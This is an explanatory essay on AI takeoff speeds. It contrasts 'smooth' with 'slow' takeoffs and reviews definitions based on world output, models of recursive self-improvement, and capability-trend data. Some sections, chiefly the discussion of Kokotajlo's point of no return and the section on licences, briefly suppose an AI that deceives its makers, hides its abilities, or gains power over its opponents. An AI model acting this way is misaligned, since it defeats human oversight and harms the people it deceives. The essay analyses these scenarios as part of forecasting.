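# Smooth or slow? AI takeoff and the speed of institutions

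## What is the difference between a smooth takeoff and a slow one?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from limited influence on the world to capability far beyond that of humans. Most accounts of it rest on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Scott Alexander (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the loop by the share of AI research that AI does. A coding assistant that does 1% of the work lets its makers finish their next product a little sooner. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do whatever human minds can do, could by definition do all of it. The usual end point is superintelligence, a machine far better than people at practically every intellectual task.

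A slow takeoff, in the ordinary sense of the word, is one that lasts a long time, while a smooth takeoff is one in which capability rises along a predictable line instead of leaping above it. People who write about takeoffs disagree about how long one would last and, separately, about how smooth it would be. Since 2018, though, many writers in the field have said "slow takeoff" when they meant a smooth one, so a reader who takes the phrase literally may picture decades when the writer has three years in mind.

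### Doubling times

The doubling time of a growing quantity is how long it takes to double. If a quantity that is 100 today grows linearly, it gains the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If it grows exponentially, it multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time stays fixed. If it grows faster than exponentially, its doubling time shrinks. In the last row of this table, each doubling takes half as long as the previous one.

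| Growth from 100 | Reaches 200 | Reaches 400 | Reaches 800 | Reaches 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (100 more each year) | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years | 15 years |
| Exponential (doubles each year) | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| Faster than exponential | 12 months | 18 months | 21 months | 22.5 months |

All three start with a doubling that takes a year, so an observer at month 12 could not tell them apart by that doubling alone. Someone who then assumed exponential growth would expect 400 at month 24, but on the last row the quantity passes 1,600 six weeks before that. Each doubling on that row takes half as long as the one before, so all of them fit into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). The curve is a hyperbola, 200/(2 − t) with t in years, which goes to infinity as t approaches 2. Nothing real follows such a curve to the end, since some input runs out, but real things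 can follow one for a long time. World output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic pattern, according to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* (2020). The hyperbola passes through every value in turn before the two years are up, so its growth is smooth but very fast.

### The clock

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed takeoffs by how long a machine takes to get from roughly human-level intelligence to strong superintelligence, which he defined as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

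Bostrom cared about the length of a takeoff because of what people could do in that time. According to Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting decades would give governments and other institutions time to react to new developments in AI. Developers could also test a series of systems, each somewhat more powerful than the last, without staking everything on one test. In a takeoff lasting hours, nobody outside the project developing the AI has time to act, so what happens inside the project determines the outcome.

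Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, sets out his reasoning as an equation: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. If effort doubles while recalcitrance halves, intelligence grows four times as fast. Bostrom expected effort to rise once a human-level machine attracted money and attention, and to rise much further after the crossover, his term for the point at which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. He also expected recalcitrance to fall. Grace doubts that the argument holds. She thinks its most controversial step is the assumption that either a high ratio of effort to recalcitrance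 will produce explosive growth even before the crossover, or the crossover is already close when a machine reaches human level. If neither is true, the argument gives no reason to expect the machine to reach the crossover within a few years.

Any figure in months depends on the chosen start and end points, and Bostrom's are hard to observe. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" very slippery terms and prefers to measure a takeoff by AI's effects on the outside world, such as how many years of progress in batteries, materials or robotics, at the old human pace, happen in one calendar year. Others would not use calendar time. Barnett mentions a proposal to measure a takeoff by the amount of work it takes to make AI systems safe, which is harder to count, and Tobias Baumann would allow for how fast society and politics are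 changing.

### The shape

The standard measure of a takeoff's shape comes from Grace's work at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. In 2007, the best chess program on a long-running rating list rose by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress in one step. AI Impacts found that steps worth more than about ten years are rare. At the time of writing, it had verified about five and knew of several other likely ones, but had not finished searching. It excluded measures that start from zero, because the first instance of anything new is an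 infinite increase and so is uninformative.

Measuring a discontinuity in years can mislead, because "years" here means an amount of progress, not a stretch of time. A two-year discontinuity in a quantity that gains ten points a year is a jump of twenty points. In a quantity that doubles every four months, it is six doublings, a 64-fold increase.

Barnett inverted Grace's idea to define a continuous takeoff as one in which the development of powerful AI is "roughly in line with what we would have expected by extrapolating from past progress". Some readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental", because a mathematically continuous curve can be almost vertical. Barnett also points out that progress from 1800 to 1900 was much faster than from 1700 to 1800, so someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution. Whether a rise counts as continuous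 therefore depends on which part of the past one extrapolates from, and AI Impacts admits to using judgment in that choice.

Recursive self-improvement can also count as smooth under this definition. AI Impacts points out that a feedback loop in AI research would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. If growth sped up enough, though, it would look much like one to the people living through it, so someone can expect no discontinuity and still expect to be overwhelmed by AI. AI Impacts was not convinced that such a loop would run that fast, since feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate.

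### Four combinations

A takeoff can be smooth or jumpy, and either kind can be short or long. Past technologies include an example of each.

In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), Barnett describes rifles improving gradually over a long time, with slightly better guns each decade and no sudden leap in accuracy that he could find. Countries that could manufacture rifles still gained a large strategic advantage over those that could not, so a smooth path does not guarantee an even balance of power. An AI takeoff that followed this pattern would be slow by Bostrom's standard as well as smooth.

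Chess programs improved slowly but not smoothly. They had been improving for half a century when, in 2007, they gained five years' worth of progress in one step. An AI takeoff could follow the same pattern if a surprise discovery produced a human-level machine and shortages of chips or energy then held it near that level for decades.

The atomic bomb is the natural example of a rise that was both jumpy and short. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Paul Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule that a worse version of a technology usually comes first and has almost as large an effect. The American bomb project took about three years, from 1942 to the first test in July 1945, and no slightly weaker atomic bomb came first. People in the field nicknamed the closest AI scenario "foom". In it, a single system quickly becomes too competent for the rest of the world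 to control. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this scenario in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

The remaining combination is a takeoff that is both smooth and short, which ordinary speech has no good word for. Barnett's example is computer-generated faces. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018, little more than four years later, they produced nearly photorealistic ones. According to Barnett, no project leapt far ahead of the others during that time; each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power. He offers no measured trend line for this, so it is an informed reading of the record and not a test by Grace's method.

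Alexander compares this combination to the face of Mount Everest. It is gradual and continuous, in that any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but nobody would want to ski down it. He was writing about a forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Davidson's main scenario contains no jumps. Bostrom would class the last stretch, from AGI to superintelligence, as moderate, and Alexander had earlier called this kind of takeoff "slow".

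### How "slow" came to mean "smooth"

The usage goes back to *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which contrasted two shapes that the development of AGI might take. It called a breakthrough within a small group a "fast takeoff" and a continuous, much more widely spread acceleration a "slow takeoff". Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined by the growth of world output. He disagreed with those who expected a fast one mostly about the time before powerful AGI exists. He thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then, while his opponents imagined a world much like that of 2018 in which someone was about to gain a decisive advantage.

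"Slow" in this sense does not imply a later date, and Christiano expects large effects earlier than his opponents do. Alexander goes further, arguing that if the two curves are drawn on the same axes, the "slow" line is higher at every point, so a "slow" takeoff is in some sense necessarily the faster one. In the smooth world, early AI has been speeding up research for years, whereas in the jumpy world that help comes only after the crucial insight. The comparison assumes that the two worlds are otherwise alike. Actual forecasters differ on more than shape, and a person who expects a smooth takeoff may also expect it to begin later. Christiano himself no longer argues for long timelines. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two.

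Raymond Arnold, a writer on AI safety who posts as Raemon, objected to the term "slow takeoff" in 2024. He had long taken it to mean a takeoff that lasts longer by the calendar. He thought Christiano had popularised the phrase, and that the confusion stuck because Christiano happened to expect a rise that was both smoother and later. Arnold worried that policymakers starting to pay attention to AI would hear "slow", assume they had more time, and confuse the shape of a takeoff with its timing when making plans. He asked people to say "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

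He also weakly expected smooth takeoffs to be shorter on average than sharp ones, the opposite of what people assume when they equate smooth with slow. His reason was that in a smooth takeoff the AI available at any time helps to make more and better AI, whereas a sharp takeoff suggests that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end.

That reason is better evidence that the takeoff will finish early than that it will be short. If AI begins to help years before it reaches human level, the takeoff, counted from that first help, may well last longer than a sudden one, even though it ends sooner. Some who answered Arnold defended the old terms on the related ground that "fast" can describe the slope of the curve, which makes the sudden takeoff fast however late it comes. Someone who leaves Los Angeles by car on Monday may reach New York before someone who flies there on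 Friday, but flying is still faster than driving. Another reply gave an example of a takeoff that starts late but is short. Suppose that plain scaling leads to superintelligence, that AI able to transform the world takes a training run of 3 × 10³³ operations, and that superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Both could be far off today and yet arrive within a year of each other, so the takeoff would be distant, smooth and short.

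One commenter thought that "smooth" and "gradual" were hardly safer terms, since they too suggest that ordinary people would have time to notice and take control. This concern has some merit. The AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA associates slow takeoff with output growing 10–30% a year before accelerating further, and says its key advantage is time to adapt. But that time depends on how long the growth lasts before it accelerates, which the growth rate alone does not determine. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) distinguishes the danger of a short takeoff, which leaves society no time to work out a response, from the danger of a jump, which can carry capabilities past the safety measures and rules in place at the time.

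Politicians and officials use this vocabulary too. In August 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong (Fortune, 2025). His statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), describes a "rapid take-off" as one in which the leading model improves itself, leaves the others far behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. He countered that the leading models clustered around similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were growing more specialised. This is reasonable evidence against one project leaping ahead of the rest, but not about how long takeoff will take, because competing models can stay level with one another while all of them improve at the pace of Davidson's three years.

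## What does a definition based on world output measure?

Christiano's "slow takeoff" is a prediction about world output, or gross world product, which is the value of everything the world produces in a year. In *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. World output currently takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require average growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%.

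"Complete" means that the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. A takeoff is slow by output if it meets this condition and fast by output otherwise. Without the condition, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because an economy that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over any four years that include it. Christiano chose output because he thought much faster growth would be a simple consequence of very powerful AI and a good indicator of its other effects, including large military advantages.

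He argued that AI would follow his rule that a slightly worse version comes first and has almost as large an effect. An AI slightly less capable than the most powerful kind might not be enough for 100% growth a year but could be enough for 50%, and he guessed that years would separate the two. Developers have a financial reason not to skip the intermediate stage. If a developer can raise some sum to train a system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much for a system that could only transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits.

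### Shrinking doublings

The definition covers takeoffs of very different lengths. Suppose that each doubling of world output takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took, starting with a doubling that takes four years. The doublings take 4, 4r, 4r² years and so on, for a total of 4/(1 − r) years. On a smooth curve, a doubling that starts with T years of that total left takes T(1 − r) years. The four-year doubling therefore ends with 4r/(1 − r) years left, and the first one-year doubling begins with 1/(1 − r) years left. The gap between them is (4r − 1)/(1 − r) years.

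| r | Formal total | When the first one-year doubling begins | By output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 years | 11 years after the four-year doubling ends | Slow |
| 0.5 | 8 years | 2 years after | Slow |
| 0.3 | 5.7 years | About 3½ months after | Slow |
| 0.26 | 5.4 years | About 3 weeks after | Slow |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 3 months before the four-year doubling ends | Fast |

The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is at r = 1/4. With r = 1/2, annual growth is 14%, 17%, 20% and 25% during the four-year doubling, then 33%, 50% and 100%. With r just above 1/4, it is 11%, 14%, 20% and 32%, and output doubles in the fifth year. Both takeoffs are slow under the output definition. In the second case, a government that waited for the four-year doubling to finish before deciding that a takeoff was under way would have almost no time left before the one-year doubling began. It would have had earlier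 signs, though, since growth of 11% is about three times today's rate.

So for a curve like this, Christiano's test depends only on the curve's shape, specifically whether r is above one quarter. The test guarantees at least four years between the start of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling, but nothing about how long the world has after that.

The formal total is a property of the formula, not a forecast, because no real economy could follow the curve to its end. Models that economists have fitted to real data call for the same caution. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, reports that David Roodman's model of world output, when extrapolated, reaches infinity at a median date of 2047. Kokotajlo adds that Roodman would probably agree that nobody should use this to predict when AI will transform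 the world.

### Ten thousand years of doublings

Christiano's remark about eight-year and two-year doublings generalizes his definition to a pattern in which output should double in 4n years before it first doubles in n years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), for which Kokotajlo was the corresponding author, checks that pattern against the past. It uses estimates of world output from Wikipedia, mostly from a dataset by J. Bradford DeLong that begins in one million BC. For each date, it determines how long output had taken to double, and whether output had ever doubled within four times as long before that doubling began.

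The pattern appears to have failed twice. Output doubled in 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. Records for that period are sparse, so AI Impacts estimated the earlier growth roughly. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years, and at that pace the $1.8 billion needed to double it would have taken about 45,000 years. The years after 1300 were nearly a third case, but output had already doubled once in the 1,200 years up to 1200, and part of the later growth was recovery from a decline between 1100 and 1300.

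The Industrial Revolution is not among the exceptions, so it was slow by this test. This partly supports Christiano, but the check covers only a few accelerations, and both exceptions fall where the data are thinnest. The exceptions are also consecutive and follow the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, so they may be one transition that coarse dates have split in two. According to a note from May 2020, the spreadsheet behind the check was temporarily wrong, and the note was still there when AI Impacts last updated the page that September. The check suggests that a takeoff that is fast by output would be rare but not unprecedented.

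### The slightly worse AI

Yudkowsky rejects the premise of Christiano's argument. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he accepted that one can always find a precursor by looking hard enough, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the effect, or even 10%. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design, but they have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon.

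Yudkowsky compares recursive self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. Each fission releases neutrons that may cause more fissions, and the multiplication factor is the average number of fissions that each one causes. The reaction dies away at a factor of 0.999 and grows by itself at 1.001. An hour before the first reactor in Chicago went critical, it was almost critical but of little use as a source of power. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought that the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour, which is far too short for the world economy to double.

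Christiano replied to the chimpanzee comparison that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a large gain in those abilities. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that a modest change to a brain can open up many fields at once. Developers need not find a less general kind of AI first, and spend four years doubling the world economy with it, before they find the more general kind.

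Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the speed of the feedback loop. Christiano expected a crossover at which AI would contribute as much to research as people do, doubling the speed of the whole field. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He argued that AI should overtake people when it is improving about as fast as they are, not when its abilities are already doubling every ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough to find that crossover.

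His other main example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he saw as a break in the trend. Christiano thought that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had been working. He expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars in AI by the time it became transformative, which would leave few easy wins for a newcomer. Yudkowsky thought that the crucial prototype could still come from a neglected part of a well-funded field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did.

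In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander sided mostly with Christiano. AI systems that write code probably already help AI research a little. A sudden takeoff would require a long stretch in which better systems add almost nothing, followed by superintelligence, and Alexander saw no particular evidence for such a gap. He noted that the debate was hard to settle because Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, and the two worlds look the same until the end. When he wrote, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the probability of a takeoff that is slow as measured by world output at 69%, about four points lower than before the debate.

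### Flat until late

A takeoff can also count as fast by this definition even if AI improved gradually throughout. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI-driven part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates. AI capability then rises for years while output stays nearly flat.

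Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because total output goes from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that doubling starts, AI produces only about 1% of human output. Total output therefore roughly doubles over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output takes it just past a full doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow under the output-based definition.

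If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output starts when AI produces half as much as people do, and takes the total from 1.5 to 3. Over the previous four years, the economy has grown by only about half on top of its ordinary growth. The takeoff is therefore fast by the output definition, even though AI output has grown by the same factor every year, without a jump. The critics' point holds in this model, where a takeoff counts as fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year.

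Christiano thought that AI output was growing faster than threefold when he replied, but he expected several things to slow it. People and AI together may produce more than the sum of what each produces alone, and he put perhaps 30% on one form of this alone making the takeoff clearly slow. AI research also needs computers and large experiments, which will not multiply as fast as AI workers. But companies may use most of their AI systems for AI research, so progress could speed up when AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions. In his reply he gave 40–50% to a fast takeoff by his own definition, up from 30% in 2018. Most of that probability was close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he gave under 10% to sudden leaps.

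Measured output also depends on which goods the statisticians count. Suppose they measure output by the cost of a fixed basket of goods, and AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper. A basket that cost $100 now costs $55, so the same spending buys 1.8 times as much. If AI instead makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about $50, and the same spending buys only about twice as much. The second AI is far more capable, but measured output is only about 10% higher. Christiano accepted that some ways of valuing AI research would give a fast takeoff and others a slow one. He suggested that the fairest reading of what he had meant would use the valuations of "alien accountants looking at earth", and he thought a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely by that measure.

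### Before output moves

Kokotajlo's objection would remain even if everyone agreed on how to measure world output. He argues that the important event is the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how the AI transition turns out, and that it could come years before output accelerates. Advances in AI cause both the point of no return and the acceleration, but the two may require different AI abilities and follow after different delays. He compares forecasting AI from economic growth to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

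Some of his scenarios depend on cost. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth the price as the power behind a political faction, whereas AI that speeds up the whole economy may have to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. Others depend on time. New products have to be designed, tested, manufactured and sold against established competitors, which may take longer than seizing power. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with bad goals might not need to conquer anyone. If a faulty safety method had produced it, it would only have to support the people already telling governments that the method worked. Rival superpowers could also keep their best AI off the market, so that growth stays ordinary, or AI persuasion tools could damage public reasoning until nobody could agree on a response.

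Kokotajlo offered colonial history as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and it was already clear which part of the world would dominate, but world output did not accelerate strongly until around 1850. Christiano thought growth had been remarkable well before then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and came to see the precedent as weaker support for his case.

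Christiano and Kokotajlo ended closer to agreement than they began. In a modern version of the colonial case, Christiano would not be surprised if American output doubled in 15 years and then in seven, with a cautious observer recognising a new kind of growth only at the end of the second doubling. But if the point of no return came before then, the observer would have recognised the change too late. Kokotajlo does not claim that this must happen, and he allows that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. His scenarios make an early point of no return plausible but do not show how likely it is.

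He would instead judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. It is slower if, for example, smaller accidents have given warning, many actors and many kinds of AI are involved, and people are aware of the risk. He admits that this standard lacks precise criteria. It can disagree with a definition based on output because new technology takes years to reach the market, while an AI that has deceived its makers needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. People may then have had years of warning from earlier systems even though output has not yet moved.

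### Licences and permits

Much of Yudkowsky's case for flat output was about law and bureaucracy. He argued in 2021 that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, but that people had to wait years for it to be approved for sale. Laws that forbid new houses will also forbid AI from building them. A company might have the technology both to build a true self-driving car and to end the world, and the world would end a few years before the car could be approved. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, governments can hold back self-driving cars, and therefore growth, but a catastrophe does not need their approval. An AI that was hiding its abilities would also hold down growth.

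Christiano answered that much of the economy is easier to change than housing or medicine. His examples were factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some countries might refuse to build them, but he thought the whole world probably wouldn't. He added that AI would not need to be everywhere, since Google alone was already about 1% of the American economy and it and its peers could reach 10–20%. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky pointed out that the entire developed world rejects open borders, even though they would also raise output enormously. But he agreed that 10% growth would count in Christiano's favour if it clearly came from widespread AI and not from recovery after a pandemic.

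Christiano also concedes that a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or cannot, for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and then one day become willing. On this view, the shape of a takeoff depends partly on institutions.

World output therefore partly measures how quickly institutions let AI into use. Take the schedule with r = 1/2, and suppose that testing, licensing and planning permission delay every effect of AI on output by three years. Each doubling takes as long as before, so the takeoff is still slow by output, but the four-year doubling ends in year 7 instead of year 4. Without the delay, the AI that exists by then could have just finished doubling the economy in a single year. If the delay disappears near the end because AI has learned to get around the rules, the postponed growth arrives almost at once, and the same AI may produce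 a takeoff that is fast by output.

A government that judges AI progress by world output therefore learns of advances late, partly because of its own procedures. The share prices of AI companies avoid some of that delay, since investors can bid them up before regulators approve a product. Kokotajlo thought share prices were a significantly better metric than world output, though still not a great one.

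## How short can a takeoff be if nothing in it jumps?

World output responds late to AI, so people estimating the length of a takeoff now mostly study AI research itself, where recursive self-improvement happens. The whole takeoff could last a few years or, under some assumptions, less than one, without needing a sudden breakthrough at any step.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Suppose that AI research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and that AI does some almost instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does 20% of the work, people can put all their hours into the other 80%, so research runs 1.25 times as fast. If AI does half, research runs twice as fast. At 80% it runs five times as fast, and at 90% ten times. The speedup is 1/(1 − s), where s is AI's share of the work, a formula computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Going from 10% to 20%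 makes research only 12.5% faster, while going from 80% to 90% doubles its speed.

To work out dates, we also need to assume that every year's worth of progress, measured at the old human pace, adds ten percentage points to AI's share. That number is made up to keep the sums easy.

| AI's share of the research | Progress at the old pace | Time on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2 years | 17 months |
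| 40% to 60% | 2 years | 12 months |
| 60% to 80% | 2 years | 7 months |
| 80% to 100% | 2 years | 2½ months |

Eight years' worth of progress takes a little over three years, and half of that progress comes in the last ten months. Nothing in the schedule counts as a discontinuity, because AI's share rises by the same amount for each unit of progress. But someone who timed the rise from 20% to 40% and assumed the rest would go at the same speed would expect the whole rise to take more than five and a half years.

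### Davidson's three years

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a much fuller model of this process. It covers the period from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In the model, AI can do more tasks when it is trained with more effective compute, which is the number of calculations in the training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute rises because developers spend more and because chips and algorithms improve, and AI speeds up those improvements as it takes over research tasks.

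Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need roughly ten thousand times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them. His central estimate was that AI would cross this gap in three years, which requires effective compute to grow more than twentyfold every year. He also gave a roughly 15% chance that AI would cross it in under a year without any discontinuity. Nobody has measured the gap, though, and if it were a hundredfold, the same growth would cross it in a year and a half.

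Davidson's measure concerns what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. He called this a capability takeoff and distinguished it from an impact takeoff, the growth of AI's effects on the world. An impact takeoff can take longer, because firms have to reorganise work, buy machines and get permits. It can also be shorter, if adoption is slow until AI can manage its own adoption and most of the effects then arrive together.

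Revenue is one measure of AI's impact. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 for which he had data. Much of that acceleration may come from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would speed up even if neither company's rate changed. By November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), was asking why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled in speed.

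### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

The task formula gives infinite speed at a share of 100%, so it isn't useful for that case. Once AI does all the research, the pace depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run and on how hard further improvements are to find.

If a developer with a fixed stock of chips makes its software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. But each improvement is usually harder to find than the one before. Let n be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/n − 1) times as long as the previous one. This means each doubling takes less time than the last if n is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, and more time if n is below 1. The last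 column of this table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| n | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a 1,000-fold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | About 6 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | Over 250 years |

Every row is smooth. Between n = 0.8 and n = 1.2 the answer falls from six years to a year and a half, and researchers cannot yet measure n that precisely. Davidson later worked on the question at Forethought, a research organisation, where he and Tom Houlden wrote *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They let n range from 0.4 to 3.6 and guessed that fully automated research had about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing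 more than ten, from better software alone. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, notes that in some economic models many years of progress happen within months.

The table assumes that AI researchers need only the chips they run on, but they also need chips for large tests of their ideas. If a company can run only so many experiments a month, doubling the number of AI researchers mostly lengthens the queue for experiments. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, similarly thinks that a large speed-up in writing code can produce a much smaller speed-up in research, though he notes that others at METR disagree. In the strictest case, which came up in the discussion of his post, half of the job is something other than coding and nothing can substitute for it, so even infinitely fast coding only doubles output.

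AI labour also costs money. According to the November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. At that rate, a researcher would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days. Spending can grow by 62% a month from a low base, but not for long.

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at spending across the field and found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the one before. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This lowers n, but n could still be above or below 1, because it can exceed 1 even when each idea is harder to find than the last.

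### Three or four months per doubling

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of software and reasoning tasks, give the same tasks to models, and work out how a model's success rate falls as the human time rises. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, begins with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model completed about half of the tasks that take a person that long, not that it worked for that long.

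METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. METR's table that January gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, before a correction in March lowered the newest values by up to a fifth. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). At four months per doubling, a horizon of one working day becomes eight working days after a year and 64 after two.

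*METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That spending could grow very fast while it was a small share of the total, but once it is a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

METR's chart cannot yet confirm or refute that prediction. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached 16 hours at 50% success in the spring of 2026. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use the rest of the title to add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

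Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose only slightly faster between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, from 150 to 167. The index agrees fairly well with the time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam gives the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months.

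Progress has varied by field. On the UK AI Security Institute's tests of autonomous hacking, the newest models scored above the earlier trend. Epoch looked for acceleration since companies began building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found some on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

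### How smooth the rise has been

Capability has stayed close to its trend in each part of the record. If the Epoch index had risen by exactly 14 points a year after GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about two points less than it did, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at that rate. By comparison, AI Impacts was looking for jumps equal to ten or more years of progress, and its chess example was equal to five.

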